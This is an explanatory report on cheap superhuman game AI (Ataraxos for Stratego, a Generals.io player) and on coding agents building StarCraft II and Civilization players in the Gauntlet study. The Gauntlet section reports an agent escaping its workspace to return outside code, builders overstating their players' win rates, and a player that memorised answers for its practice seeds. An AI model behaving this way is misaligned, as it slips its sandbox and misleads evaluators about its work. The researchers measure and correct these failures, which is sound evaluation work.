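The first version of the Ataraxos paper, *Superhuman AI for Stratego Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning and Test-Time Search*, came out in November 2025 with five authors. A sixth joined for the revised version, which *Nature* published on September 30, 2026, according to *This game-playing AI is the new champ at Stratego* (Zewe, 2026). The authors come from Carnegie Mellon, New York University, Stanford and MIT, and five of them worked on the software. The revised paper compares Ataraxos with DeepNash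 in some detail.

| | DeepNash | Ataraxos | DeepNash's use as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors | 34 | 6 | About 6 |
| Hardware | 1,024 TPU nodes for two to three months | 16 H100 GPUs for a week, plus four for four days | Not directly comparable |
| Practice games | 5.5 billion | 163 million | About 34 |
| Training examples | 5 to 10 trillion | About 50 billion | 100 to 200 |
| Cost of final run at 2025 prices | $3.0 million to $4.5 million | Under $8,000 | Roughly 500 |

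The cost of DeepNash is uncertain because the length of its run comes from one author's memory, but the two systems' costs differ so much that an error of a few weeks would not matter much. Both costs cover only compute for the final run and use 2025 rental prices, so they don't show what DeepMind spent.

Ataraxos cost less to train than DeepNash because each game was cheaper and it needed fewer games. By Sokota and colleagues' figures, training its setup and move networks cost nearly $7,000 for 163 million games, or about $43 per million. At that rate, DeepNash's 5.5 billion games would have cost about $240,000 instead of several million dollars, so cheaper games cut the cost by a factor of about 13 to 19. Needing fewer games cut it by a further factor of 34.

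### What made Ataraxos cheaper

Better learning must account for most of the reduction in the number of games. A faster chip or simulator finishes the same games sooner, but does not by itself make a player learn more from each one. Ataraxos also became a stronger player than DeepNash with its 163 million games, so the factor of 34 probably understates the improvement.

It is harder to say which ideas mattered. When the team removed the data filter, the shrinking charge and the falling learning rate one at a time, the player's strength changed substantially each time. But the team did not adjust the other settings to compensate, so these tests show how much the finished design depends on each part, rather than how much each part improved on DeepNash.

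Ataraxos used search and DeepNash did not, which complicates comparing their strength, but search probably did not decide the match against Niemeijer. Ataraxos's score of 85% corresponds to a lead of about 300 Elo points, and search added 123. Without search, it might still have scored around 74%. The estimate is crude, since Sokota and colleagues warn that Elo ratings are unreliable in Stratego, but it suggests that training alone had produced a stronger player than DeepNash.

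The lower cost per game has several causes, which the evidence only partly separates. The data filter accounts for a factor of about 2.5, leaving a factor of five to eight for newer hardware, the simulator, the size of the networks and other engineering. The paper's prices come to about $2 an hour for each DeepNash node and $2.60 for each H100. At those prices, an H100 does several times as much arithmetic per dollar, so hardware could plausibly explain most of the remaining reduction.

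Sokota and colleagues describe the simulator more fully than any other part of the engineering. It runs on the GPU alongside the networks, and instead of storing the large inputs that the networks need for training, it reconstructs them from the history of each game. The team aimed for about 10 million moves a second. At that speed, the simulator could have played all 208 billion moves of the training run in less than six hours, but the run took a week. Most of the time evidently went on running and training the networks, so a faster simulator would have saved little. A slow one could have made the project impractical on a university's hardware. However, Sokota and colleagues give no speed for DeepNash's simulator, so it is unknown how much of the saving over DeepNash came from the faster simulation.

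Ataraxos clearly owed a lot to earlier publications, though no measurement can isolate their value. Its way of reducing the charge comes from a paper that Sokota presented in 2023 with co-authors including Noam Brown, who built Libratus and Pluribus, and Marc Lanctot, who had worked on DeepNash. Its search comes from another, in 2024, co-written by David Wu, the developer of KataGo. The data filter comes from a 2025 paper on self-driving cars, a project that included Eugene Vinitsky, who also worked on Ataraxos. So the cheap final run came after several years of research, much of it by members of the same team.

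Running DeepNash's algorithm on Ataraxos's simulator and hardware would settle much of this, but nobody appears to have tried it. The full 5.5 billion games would probably cost more than $240,000, because DeepNash did not use the data filter. Sokota and colleagues asked for a match between Ataraxos and the original DeepNash, but DeepMind replied that DeepNash's code no longer worked.

The $8,000 would pay for one final run at 2025 prices, but it also leaves out whatever the team spent on experiments to find the settings. Some settings are oddly specific, such as a limit of 0.267 on the size of each adjustment to the move network, which suggests a good deal of trial and error. Sokota and colleagues have not published how much compute their research used or how many hours they worked.

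If a builder had started from what was public in 2022 and arrived at Ataraxos by itself, that would have been strong evidence of research ability, because the largest saving came from better ways of learning. Doing the same now would be much weaker evidence, because the Stratego code is public and the team has already used the same approach to set records in Hanabi, a cooperative card game. Each Hanabi network took no more than two days to train on a single GPU.

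## Generals.io: from a master's thesis to first place

A smaller project at Charles University in Prague used parts from both Stratego programs. Matej Straka, a master's student there, built a player for the online strategy game Generals.io that reached the top 25 in 2025. He then rebuilt it almost completely, and the new player took first place in 2026. *Superhuman Generals.io agent from self-play reinforcement learning* (Straka, 2026) describes the whole process, including the dead ends and the settings that nobody tested, and gives an unusually full record of how one decision led to the next.

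### The game and the program to beat

In the two-player version of Generals.io, each side starts with one base, called a general, on a grid of roughly 20 by 20 squares. Every half second, each player can move one stack of army units into a neighbouring square. When opposing stacks meet, the larger one survives but loses as many units as the smaller one had. A player wins by capturing the enemy general.

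The general produces one unit every other turn, and so does each castle a player captures. Every 50 turns, each square a player owns gains a unit. Taking a castle uses up 40 to 50 units, so the player is weaker until the castle's production makes up the loss. Players see only their own squares, the squares next to those, and the opponent's total land and army.

For years the best program was Human.exe, which a hobbyist known as EklipZ wrote without machine learning. It works through about 30 kinds of plan in a fixed order of priority and tracks where hidden armies could have gone. Straka set out to beat it with machine learning.

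### Round one: imitation, then self-play

A player that moves at random almost never captures a general on a full-size board, so it has almost no wins to learn from. Straka therefore began with imitation learning and downloaded 347,000 recorded games. Many were useless. Some lasted 20,000 moves with both sides idle, and a network trained on them learned to do nothing. Straka removed very long games, games from old versions and games in which a player was often idle. Raising the minimum rating left fewer but better games, and requiring at least one highly rated player gave the best results. That left 16,320 games, with about nine million moves.

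After three hours of training on one H100 GPU, the imitation network played at about the level of the top 150 humans. Straka then improved it through self-play with PPO, the algorithm behind OpenAI Five. The new version beat the imitation network in 69% of games and reached about the top 100, but every run produced the same kind of player, one that gathered its army and attacked. Opponents who knew how to defend could beat it. Attacking worked well enough that small changes to the strategy rarely looked like improvements.

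Straka tried two remedies. One was reward shaping, in a form designed not to change which strategy is best. It gives each position *s* a score φ(s) and adds the change in that score to the reward for every move:

shaped reward = r + φ(s′) − φ(s),

where r is the ordinary reward for winning or losing and s′ is the next position. The score was

φ = 0.3 × land + 0.3 × army + 0.4 × castles,

and each term compared the player's total with the opponent's on a scale from −1 to +1.

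Suppose φ starts at 0, rises to 0.2 when the player takes territory, and falls to −0.1 after a lost battle. The player receives an extra reward of 0.2, then loses 0.3. If φ counts as zero once the game is over, the last move adds 0.1, and the extra rewards sum to zero. The player learns sooner that taking territory was useful, but gains nothing overall from hoarding land without winning. In practice the shaping still affected the result, because training stops long before it finds the best strategy. Different weights on land, army and castles produced visibly different styles of play.

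The other remedy was to practise against a pool of three earlier versions, similar to AlphaStar's league but much smaller. In *Artificial Generals Intelligence*, Straka and Schmid (2025) tested the additions in order, with 2,000 games between each pair of agents. Reward shaping beat plain self-play in 72% of games, and adding the pool beat shaping alone in 70%. Straka later guessed that shaping accounted for most of the progress against humans, but these games suggest that the pool mattered about as much.

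The finished player trained for 36 hours on one GPU and won 54.8% of 529 games against Human.exe, a narrow but probably real lead. It ranked among the top 25 humans but won only about 10% of its games against the top five. The thesis, also called *Artificial Generals Intelligence* (2025), passed with the highest grade in September 2025, according to Charles University's record.

### The diagnosis

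Straka was unhappy that the player could not get any better, and looked for a common cause of its problems. Straka had needed imitation because a beginner on a slow simulator would hardly ever win, and reward shaping because too few games finished for the player to learn much from wins and losses alone. Both made up for a shortage of practice games. The simulator ran on ordinary processors at about 3,500 steps a second, so the GPU was idle most of the time. To save time, Straka had trained only the network's final layers during self-play.

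Straka solved this by rewriting the game in JAX, a programming library that compiles numerical code for GPUs. The new simulator stores thousands of boards as large arrays and applies the rules to all of them at once. He also wrote the network and the training loop in JAX, so that a complete round of training ran as one program without moving data off the GPU. An early version, which still used an ordinary Python loop to pass moves between the network and the simulator, was about ten times slower in small tests.

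Straka and colleagues later measured both simulators on the same 64-thread machine. The old one ran 8,800 turns a second and the new one ran 684,000, about 78 times as many. On a single GPU, the new one reached 42.8 million turns a second, about 63 times its speed on the 64-thread machine.

Training did not need all of this speed. By the published settings, the final player practised for about 40 billion turns. The old simulator would have taken 52 days to play them, so the diagnosis was right that it stood in the way. But the new simulator could have played them in 16 hours on ordinary processors, or in about 16 minutes at its top speed on one GPU. The actual run took seven days, nearly all of which must have gone on running and training the network. (Straka's web page gives a total of 260 billion timesteps without explaining what it counts.)

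A fast simulator is also worthless if its rules are wrong, because the player will learn a different game. Straka and colleagues replayed 10,000 ranked games through their simulator and compared every square after every turn with the official game's own code. All 10,000 matched until the final capture. A builder would need a check like this before spending its budget on training.

### Round two

The second player started from random weights and used no human games, reward shaping or pool of past opponents. It trained by playing against itself, with a reward based only on whether it won or lost. Straka also replaced the network, made all of it trainable and used four GPUs for a week, so we can't attribute the improvement over round one to the simulator alone.

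Random play still rarely captured a distant general, so Straka and colleagues relied on a curriculum as well as speed. At first, the two generals started between two and six steps apart. Whenever the player won at least 60% of its games against an opponent that moved at random, the distance increased, until it reached that of a real game. The curriculum partly replaced the imitation used in round one, and it needed no human data.

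The round-one network used a design from DeepNash that passes information across the board in stages. Round two used a transformer, adapted from Ataraxos's code, which can relate any two parts of the board directly. It divides the board into three-by-three blocks of squares. With smaller blocks, the player would probably have learned more per game, but each round would have been slower. Straka compared three network shapes of equal size on a smaller board. The widest, with the fewest layers, learned fastest, but Straka chose the middle one on the hunch that extra layers would matter more on a full board. The final network had 15.4 million weights, and no published test compares it with the round-one design.

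Straka dropped the opponent pool in favour of plain self-play, partly because of a 2025 comparison by Rudolph and colleagues. It covered more than 7,000 training runs and found that specialised methods for games with hidden information did no better than ordinary ones such as PPO. As in Ataraxos, a term that rewarded varied play shrank over the run. The player did no search and had no separate network for guessing what was hidden, both of which Ataraxos had. One part of its network still came to track the likely position of the enemy general, often locating it within a few dozen turns. Nobody appears to have tested whether restoring the pool would have helped.

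Sokota and colleagues had found that how such settings shrink was critical. Straka and colleagues tried different learning-rate curves in three week-long runs and found little difference, as long as the rate fell over roughly the same range. The two findings are compatible because the Ataraxos team removed the decline altogether in its tests, while Straka and colleagues changed only its shape.

**Advantage filtering.** Like Ataraxos, the player trained only on the quarter of moves with the largest advantages. According to Straka, this helps because many games are decided long before they end, so the player learns little from their last moves. To test the filter, the team trained 20 players for a day each, five at each of four settings.

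| Share of moves kept | Average Elo after 24 hours | Range across five runs |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1,991 | 1,669 to 2,133 |
| 50% | 1,956 | 1,859 to 2,007 |
| 75% | 1,898 | 1,763 to 1,989 |
| 100% | 1,748 | 1,721 to 1,796 |

Filtering clearly helped, mainly because keeping only a quarter of the moves cut the time per round from 20 seconds to about nine. The evidence that keeping 25% works better than keeping 50% is weak, since the 25% setting produced both the best and the worst of the 20 runs.

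Straka deployed a running average of the network's weights, because weights fluctuate during training and the latest version may happen to be a poor one. After each round, the average kept 99.9% of its old value and took 0.1% from the new weights. This took almost no extra compute, and after a week the averaged network was about 30 Elo points stronger than the latest one, enough to score 54% against it.

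### Did removing reward shaping help?

On the web page, Straka describes reward shaping as a stopgap that became harmful once players had plenty of practice. In the test described there, players with shaping learned more slowly at first, and their results later deteriorated. The revised paper of October 2026 reports a larger test in which players with shaping eventually did better on average. Straka and colleagues trained four players with shaping and four without, for two days each on one GPU. The players with shaping were behind for the first 1,500 rounds of training, but by 5,000 rounds they led by an average of 149 Elo points. After 10,000 rounds the lead was 93 points, although in two of the four pairs the players were level.

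These players used a smaller network and smaller boards, and had only about a fifteenth as much practice as the final player. Given the shrinking lead, shaping may make no difference in a full run, or may do harm. The project showed that a player can become the strongest in the world at this game without shaping, but not that removing shaping made the player better. Keeping it might have saved some computing time.

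### What 672 GPU-hours leaves out

The final run used four H200 GPUs for seven days, or 672 GPU-hours. That is a quarter of what Ataraxos used to train its setup and move networks, though on a newer type of GPU. The revised paper also lists the compute for its other experiments, so readers can compare the final run's compute with at least part of the research compute.

| Experiment | Runs | GPU-hours |
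|---|---|---|
| Final player | 1 run of seven days on four GPUs | 672 |
| Different curves for the shrinking settings | 3 runs of seven days on four GPUs | 2,016 |
| Advantage filtering | 20 runs of one day on one GPU | 480 |
| Reward shaping | 8 runs of two days on one GPU | 382 |
| **Total** | **32 runs** | **3,550** |

All the listed experiments together took 5.3 times as many GPU-hours as the final run. At about $2.60 per GPU-hour, the price used in Ataraxos's cost estimate, the final run would cost about $1,750 and all the listed experiments about $9,200. Both figures are probably low, because H200s usually cost more than the H100s that Ataraxos used.

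The research used more than 3,550 GPU-hours in total. The list omits the comparisons of network shapes and block sizes, at least two runs of more than 70 hours that tested another setting, and a run that failed when Straka doubled the weight on the value estimate. It also omits everything in round one and the development versions that played online before the final one. But some of the listed runs probably checked the design after the player was finished, since the revised paper's tests of filtering and shaping are larger than those on the web page. The compute Straka needed to reach the design is therefore unknown, but it was certainly more than 672 GPU-hours.

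Straka calls the final training a single "yolo" run, meaning the team committed to one configuration without knowing whether a smaller network would have done as well. A builder with a budget of 672 GPU-hours could reasonably take the same risk only if it already knew which settings to use.

Short experiments could also mislead a builder. The setting λ controls how far ahead training looks for the consequences of a move before relying on the network's own estimate. A run with λ at 0.7 was ahead of one at 0.9 for the first 70 hours, so a builder that compared them for a day would have chosen 0.7. After that, the run at 0.9 overtook it and kept extending its lead.

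### First place

The final player competed on the public ladder from April 8 to June 8, 2026, under two account names. It played 1,147 rated games against 173 accounts, and one of its accounts came first in each of the ten weekly standings that overlapped this period. It ran on a laptop without a GPU. It had the same view of the game as a human player and the same limit of one move per half second, so there was no dispute over its speed as there was with AlphaStar.

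The player won about three quarters of its games against Mithraaaa and roughly two thirds against shimatetsu, the two strongest humans, by the counts in both the revised paper and Straka's web page. The revised paper gives the records as 189–67 and 32–18, while the web page gives 172–58 and 27–12. The revised figures combine the accounts that each human confirmed owning and include 15 games played after the two months, which explains only part of the difference. The web page must also include some games from outside that period, because it gives 27 wins over shimatetsu, more than the 25 listed in the revised paper for the two months.

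The long series against Mithraaaa is especially useful evidence because Mithraaaa had 256 games to find and exploit a weakness, far more than MaNa had against AlphaStar, and still lost most of them. Both opponents knew they were facing a program, and its weights never changed. These were ordinary ladder games that nobody had arranged, so the humans may not have prepared as carefully as they would for a paid match. Even so, there is a strong case that the program was superhuman in the two-player game.

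### Judgement, borrowing and defaults

Much of the design came from other people. Straka's notes on the individual settings show how much, and how carefully the team checked each one.

| Choice | Where it came from | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Ataraxos | Compared three shapes on a smaller board |
| Training on the top 25% of moves | Ataraxos | 20 one-day runs |
| Limit of 0.267 on each adjustment | Ataraxos | None |
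| λ of 0.9 | Straka's choice, instead of Ataraxos's 0.5 | Two long runs against 0.7 |
| Range of the learning rate | Straka's tuning | Several runs, including three of a week each |
| Equal value for early and late wins | Straka's reasoning about the game | Observed behaviour |
| PPO's limit on changes in probability | Default | None |
| Rate of weight averaging | Default | None |
| Weight on the value estimate | Default | Doubling it broke training |

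Valuing early and late wins equally shows how knowledge of the game could help. Many projects make distant rewards count for less, which speeds up learning. Straka found that in Generals.io this made a losing player stall to postpone defeat when it should have gambled on a comeback, and a winning player take needless risks to finish sooner.

The most valuable decisions were about what to work on. In July 2025, Straka and Schmid planned to move the simulator to JAX and to try both a network built around the map's connections and methods from game theory that would make the player harder to exploit. Only the move to JAX went ahead. It took judgement to choose this over more sophisticated algorithms and to discard a training process that had just produced the best program in the world. The July plan predates the first Ataraxos paper, so Straka did not get the idea of a faster simulator from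 it.

None of this required a new learning algorithm. If a builder had started from round one and found the same solution, it would have shown that it could recognise a common cause of several failures, which is a large part of research. We could not tell this from the final score alone, because a builder could also reach that score by copying Ataraxos from the start.

Generals.io is no longer an unsolved game, and Straka has published the simulator and the player. The player had fallen to second on the ladder by the time Straka wrote the web page. Arnold reports in *Generals bot competition* (2026) that the bot in first place belongs to the winner of the one-week phase of a contest on a modified version of the game. Arnold, who had little experience of training players against each other, came third of 116 in that phase, using a little over $1,000 of donated computing.

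## AI agents that build players for StarCraft II and Civilization

In Gauntlet, the protocol for testing coding agents mentioned at the start, AI systems make the main design decisions, which people made for all the players described so far. Huang and Xiao gave the agents games ranging from small browser games to StarCraft II and Civilization. In results through July 17, 2026, the best agents produced programs that won full games of both StarCraft II and Civilization, but only against the games' own computer opponents. The programs consisted of rules and calculations that the agents wrote, rather than trained neural networks.

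### One session and a hidden exam

Each builder works alone in a single session. Its instructions are to write a player, run it, study the data and keep revising until it is confident, with no advice on strategy or method. For StarCraft II, the builder receives the raw protocol for communicating with the game and a plain program for running matches. For Civilization, it also gets a reference guide to the interface, but Huang and Xiao removed every example player from the software. For the browser games, the builder gets a copy of the game that it can run and usually 13 practice seeds, the numbers that determine a game's random events.

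The smaller games ran under automated control. For Civilization and most of the StarCraft II sessions, a person pasted in the prompt and gave no further input. The hidden exam is 80 games for the main browser game, 16 for StarCraft II (four on each of four maps) and 12 for Civilization.

Huang and Xiao distinguish between the strength of one player and the reliability of the system that built it. If player *i* wins wᵢ of its *m* exam games, and the system has built *n* players in separate sessions, then

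score of player i = wᵢ/m,

score of the system = (w₁/m + w₂/m + … + wₙ/m)/n.

Three players built by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 won 14, 2 and 12 of 16 games against one StarCraft II opponent. Their scores are 87.5%, 12.5% and 75%, which average to a system score of about 58%. A thousand more games with the first player would measure that player's score more precisely, but would not show whether another session would produce a similar player. That requires more sessions, which are expensive, so most of the results come from two to four sessions per model.

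In an early version of the setup, one agent's software got out of its workspace and returned a program from elsewhere. Huang and Xiao set aside all nine runs in that batch and fixed the fault.

### A game that no model had seen

A model may have read strategy guides or even complete programs for a well-known game during its training. To avoid this, Huang and Xiao wrote their own game and never released it. It is a roguelike, a type of game that generates its levels at random. The player has to dodge dense streams of bullets, kill enemies, collect experience, choose upgrades and destroy a series of bosses within 90,000 steps. Two simpler programs used for comparison won none of the 80 exam games.

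| Builder | Developer | Average share of exam games won |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | Anthropic | 0% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | Anthropic | 5.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 7.1% |
| MiniMax M3 | MiniMax | 10.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | 12.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 19.4% |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 41.2% |
| Fable 5 | Anthropic | 82.5% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | OpenAI | 86.25% |

These are the results at each model's best tested setting.

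The comparison between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 is the best controlled, because both models had the same prompt, tools and effort setting. Fable 5's four players won 80, 69, 64 and 51 games, while Opus 4.8's won 47, 45, 21 and 19. Only two of the 70 ways to divide eight results equally between two models give one model the four best. If the models were equally good, the probability of this happening would be 2/70, or about 0.03. So Fable 5 was probably the better builder for this game, although eight sessions are too few to say by how much.

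A higher effort setting did not always produce a better player. GPT-5.6-sol's score rose from 50% to 58% to 86% as the setting increased, but Opus 4.8's fell from 32% to 18% before reaching 41% at the highest setting.

The programs' designs help explain their scores. The weakest programs reacted only to the current moment, and one by Haiku 4.5 kept fleeing the enemies its weapon had to hit. The strongest, by Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-sol, used the observed speed of every visible bullet to predict its position. At each step, they scored several courses of action against updated predictions and made the first move of the best one.

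Suppose the player can dodge left or right. Left is safer for the next step, but two bullets will cross there five steps later. A program that scores only the next step goes left and may get trapped, while one that looks ten steps ahead goes right. This resembles the search in AlphaGo, except that the builder wrote a scoring formula instead of training a network to score positions.

Longer programs were not necessarily better. A 353-line player by Fable 5 won all 80 games, while another, with 663 lines, modelled danger more thoroughly but took more risks and won 51.

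The game also contains an undocumented trap. If the player kills the first boss while at full health, another chain of enemies appears with about 70 million health points. Three players included code to deal with this. In one session, Fable 5 discovered the rule partly by experiment and partly by reading the game's compressed source code, which the builder had because it needed to run the game. This shows that Fable 5 could investigate a system, but not that it could have worked out the rule from play alone. Winning also didn't require knowing about the trap, since the player that won all 80 games overpowered the extra enemies.

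### Two mistakes that the smaller games exposed

Huang and Xiao also tested 15 existing browser games, and in two of them a score could easily mislead. In one of them, an artillery game, a player had stored the shots that worked on its practice seeds, so it would have looked skilled if tested only on those seeds. It won 13 of 80 unseen exam games, while players that calculated each shot from the wind and the shell's path won 66 to 79.

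Huang and Xiao made the other mistake themselves when a packaging error left the description of the interface out of a racing game. The game seemed to separate strong builders from weak ones, but the players that appeared to succeed were repeating a single action. After Huang and Xiao found the error and restored the description, every model they retested scored between 96% and 100%, and they withdrew the earlier result.

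Human scores from an earlier study allow a rough comparison on nine of these games. On each, the best player built by any model scored 1.03 to 4.29 times the human median. But the humans had only two minutes and one attempt, while the builders could practise beforehand. Even a trivial program beat the human median on two of the nine games.

### StarCraft II

StarCraft II has ten levels of built-in opponent. The seventh, Elite, is the strongest without unfair advantages. The top three have advantages including sight of the whole map and faster collection of resources (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2018, *TStarBots*). Every player in the Gauntlet study used the Terran race, and the game paused while the player chose its orders. Pausing avoided the dispute over speed that surrounded AlphaStar, but made the task easier than playing in real time.

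| Opponent | Builder | Wins in 16 exam games, by session |
|---|---|---|
| Elite | Opus 4.8 | 0, 0 |
| Elite | GPT-5.6-sol, second-highest effort | 8, 3 |
| Elite | GPT-5.6-sol, highest effort, automated session | 11 |
| Elite | Fable 5 | 14, 2, 12 |
| Cheater: Insane, the hardest level | Fable 5 | 0 in every session |

Fable 5's results against Elite varied so much between sessions that a single session could have suggested either that it had nearly mastered this opponent or that it had little chance of winning. The results varied less at other levels. Fable 5's players won all 16 games against Harder, two levels below Elite, and between seven and 13 against Very Hard, the level in between.

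Fable 5's best player against Elite is a 958-line program. It manages workers, supplies, production and new bases, and keeps track of enemy buildings it can no longer see. If its units die without a visible cause, it infers that a hidden enemy is nearby. After winning the main battle, it searches the map for the remaining enemy buildings. The prompt mentioned none of these functions. The program has no instructions for particular maps, seeds or enemy races, so it cannot have won by looking up stored answers.

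One of Opus 4.8's players was slightly longer, at 1,027 lines, and lost every game against Elite. It waited until its army was about twice as large before attacking, which gave the opponent time to grow faster, and it had no reliable way to find the last buildings. Huang and Xiao think the late attack may explain the losses, but they did not test this by changing only the timing, and the programs differ in other ways.

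They also compare these players with earlier systems in which a language model chose actions throughout the game. The best of those systems won a quarter of its games against Elite. Fable 5's best player won seven eighths of its games without calling a model, but the settings differed, so the comparison is rough.

### How good the opponents are

StarCraft II's built-in opponents are far weaker than the humans a superhuman player would have to beat. DeepMind put the Elite opponent at around gold level, a middling human league. AlphaStar's first imitation network beat Elite in 95% of games before any self-play. Sun and colleagues cite an informal forum estimate that puts the Insane opponent between the 50th and 70th percentile of ranked human players.

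Win rates against StarCraft II's built-in AI can be a misleading measure of a player's strength. Researchers at the Chinese company Tencent built two players for one race on one map. TStarBot1 used reinforcement learning to choose among predefined orders, and TStarBot2 followed hand-written rules. Against Insane, the hardest level of the built-in AI, TStarBot1 won 81% of its games and TStarBot2 won 90%. In informal games against humans in the Platinum and Diamond leagues, well below professional level, TStarBot1 won two and lost nine, while TStarBot2 won two and lost seven.

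TStarBot2 did better than TStarBot1 against the built-in opponents, but TStarBot1 won every game between the two, because it attacked very early and TStarBot2 had no defence against that. Humans who noticed the early attacks could then beat TStarBot1 every time. Fable 5's best player won 14 of 16 games against Elite, but it could have a similar weakness and could still lose to a good amateur.

*StarSkirmish Bench* (McPheeters, 2026) uses stronger opponents and an older game, StarCraft: Brood War. Language models have one hour to write a player in C++, and can practise against programs of varying strength, up to Stardust, the strongest human-written entrant. In a later round, a newer model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at its highest effort setting, had the best overall score, but its players won only 7% of their games against the three best human-written programs (McPheeters, 2026, *StarSkirmish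 Bench v0.2*).

The one-hour limit makes this a harder test than Gauntlet, and the games and models are different, so it's unclear how much of the gap comes from the opponents. Still, Fable 5's 14 wins against Elite don't show that it can match the best programs people have written. McPheeters also found that the best predictor of a model's score was how many practice games it played against the seven strongest opponents. Better models may also choose better practice, so this correlation doesn't show that the practice raised their scores, but it is a reason to look at how a builder spends its time.

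### Civilization

For Civilization, Huang and Xiao used Freeciv, an open-source version of the game, in which each side founds cities, develops technology and raises armies over hundreds of turns. They ran it through *CivRealm* (2024), a research environment. CivRealm's own test agent used a language model to choose each unit's actions, giving it a five-by-five area of the map around the unit. Such agents struggled to survive a full game.

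In the Gauntlet version, the player faced one opponent on a small map with a single landmass and could win only by destroying every enemy city and unit within 750 turns. This is hard because capturing a large rival's capital can split its empire into new civilizations, and a single surviving unit keeps a rival in the game.

Three Fable 5 sessions each built a player to face the novice opponent. The first player won four of its 12 exam games. With so few games, its true win rate could plausibly be anywhere from 14% to 61%. The other two players were still taking their exams when Huang and Xiao finalized their results. The second had won both of its finished games, and the third had lost all seven.

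In all 15 defeats, the player was still alive at the deadline, and in nine it was ahead on the game's own score. Fable 5 had evidently written programs that could build an empire but often could not finish off an opponent.

The opponent was also weak. Novice is the second-lowest of seven levels and develops technology more slowly than a normal player, according to Freeciv21's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, the documentation for an offshoot of Freeciv. The same page describes the AI as too easy for experienced players because it is predictable. The text is more than 20 years old and may not exactly match the version in the study, but beating this opponent is clearly much easier than beating the best humans.

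The three sessions had no contact with each other, but their programs shared most of their strategy. All three planned routes according to the terrain, rushed towards a technology for capturing cities, and attacked with massed units instead of sending them one by one. The programs were organised differently and ranged from 1,428 to 1,862 lines. Because the same model wrote all three, we cannot tell how much of the shared strategy came from experiment and how much from the model's prior knowledge of the game.

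The second player also calculated the odds of each battle for itself, because Fable 5 had decided that the game's estimates were unreliable. In a simplified form of the calculation, a battle is a series of exchanges. The attacker wins each with probability *p*, and needs *k* wins before the defender gets *m*. The attacker's chance of winning the battle is

P = p^k × Σ C(k + j − 1, j) × (1 − p)^j, for j from 0 to m − 1,

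where *j* is the number of exchanges the attacker loses along the way and C counts the possible orders. If each side needs three wins and p is 0.6, P is 0.6³ × (1 + 3 × 0.4 + 6 × 0.4²), or about 0.68. If hidden city walls reduce p to 0.43, P falls to about 0.37. The program cannot see the walls, but it keeps a "surprise" score for each city, which rises when attacks fail unexpectedly and fades over time. A high score leads it to assume that the city has walls.

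### Rules instead of learning

The players that Huang and Xiao describe in detail rely on rules, route-finding, simulation and formulas, with numbers that the builder chose after watching practice games. None of them contains a neural network that the builder trained. The surprise score is the closest thing to learning in these players, and it only adjusts an estimate during one game.

The instructions did not prevent builders from training a network, but hand-written rules were probably a sensible choice. They are quick to test, and TStarBot2 had already shown that they could beat the built-in opponents. Huang and Xiao, citing Sun and colleagues, write that only dedicated reinforcement-learning systems had previously reached this standard from the raw interface. But TStarBot2, Sun and colleagues' more successful player against Insane, used no learning.

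The results therefore provide little evidence of whether Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-sol could have built something like Ataraxos or the Generals.io player. A builder in Gauntlet never had to stabilise self-play, keep GPUs busy or decide whether a disappointing training run needed more time.

### What the session records show

The builders had to run experiments and judge the results, which is part of any research. Huang and Xiao recorded how the builders did this. They reconstructed 2,432 successive versions of players from 88 sessions and ran many of them through the exam. This let them judge the process separately from the finished player.

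In the average session, scores rose quickly at first and then levelled off. Sonnet 4.6's players reached about 98% of their final score by halfway through the session. Opus 4.8's players had reached only about 81% of theirs by then, and they kept improving into the last quarter. Sonnet 4.6 tended to continue long after it had stopped making progress, while stronger models chose to stop sooner after their progress ended.

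The three Civilization sessions took between five and just over seven hours each, but longer sessions did not reliably produce better players. In StarCraft II, the fastest and cheapest of the three Fable 5 sessions against Elite produced the best player. The time and money spent on a session are therefore poor guides to the quality of its player, and a builder that keeps working may just be elaborating a bad plan.

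Most of the browser games came with only 13 practice seeds, and testing version after version on the same seeds can make progress look greater than it is. Suppose a builder writes ten versions that each win half their games in the long run, and tests each one on 12 games. If the results are independent, the luckiest version will win 8.6 games on average, so the builder will estimate that version's win rate at 72%. Running it on the same seeds again won't correct the mistake if the game is deterministic, because the lucky wins will repeat. Twelve new games would usually bring the estimate back towards 50%.

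The builders' final claims were often too optimistic, as are the ratings that AI agents give their own chess engines. In the first Fable 5 session on Civilization, the builder estimated that its player would win about 55% to 70% of new games, but the player won 33%. In one StarCraft II session, the builder froze its player, tested it on 12 new scenarios and reported nine wins, all of which the researchers reproduced. The same player won only seven of 16 games in the official exam, though a gap of that size could easily be due to chance.

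Huang and Xiao examined ten extreme cases in which a builder reported a win but its player won none of its 80 exam games, and found that every reported win had some real basis. Three of the wins could be reproduced under the official rules. In two cases the builder had allowed itself more steps than the exam did, and in five it had tested on a substitute that it built after the packaging error in the racing game. The builders had run the tests they described but drew conclusions that those tests could not support.

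Some sessions also appear to have discarded their best work. In 40 of 50 sessions on games scored by winning and speed, and 21 of 36 on games scored by points, an earlier version did better in the exam than the one the builder delivered. These figures exaggerate the problem because, as with the lucky version above, picking the best of many versions by their results will select some that were only lucky. But a builder that keeps its old versions and compares them on new games would avoid at least some of these losses.

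Records of this kind show an examiner whether a builder produced a strong player through careful comparisons or by luck, which the player's strength alone cannot show. Only the careful builder has demonstrated a skill that is likely to carry over to another project. However, reading the records is more subjective than counting wins. When Huang and Xiao had a judge sort failures by whether the fault lay in the player's model of the game, its strategy or its execution, repeated passes did not agree in any of three cases.

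## AI agents that write chess engines, write competing bots and train a Tetris player

Gauntlet's builders had to work out an unfamiliar game and then face fixed opponents of modest strength. Three other trials focus on different parts of the job. In one, builders wrote chess engines, whose design is well known. In another, they revised programs against rivals that were also changing. In the third, they ran hundreds of experiments to improve a Tetris player. The Tetris trial involved no training, though people often describe it as one AI training another.

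### Chess engines in 17 languages

Programs overtook the best humans at chess long ago, but chess is still a useful test because anyone can measure the result. Published tables list how many positions can be reached in a given number of moves, so comparing an engine's counts with them exposes mistakes in how it implements the rules. The engine can also play against many opponents of known strength.

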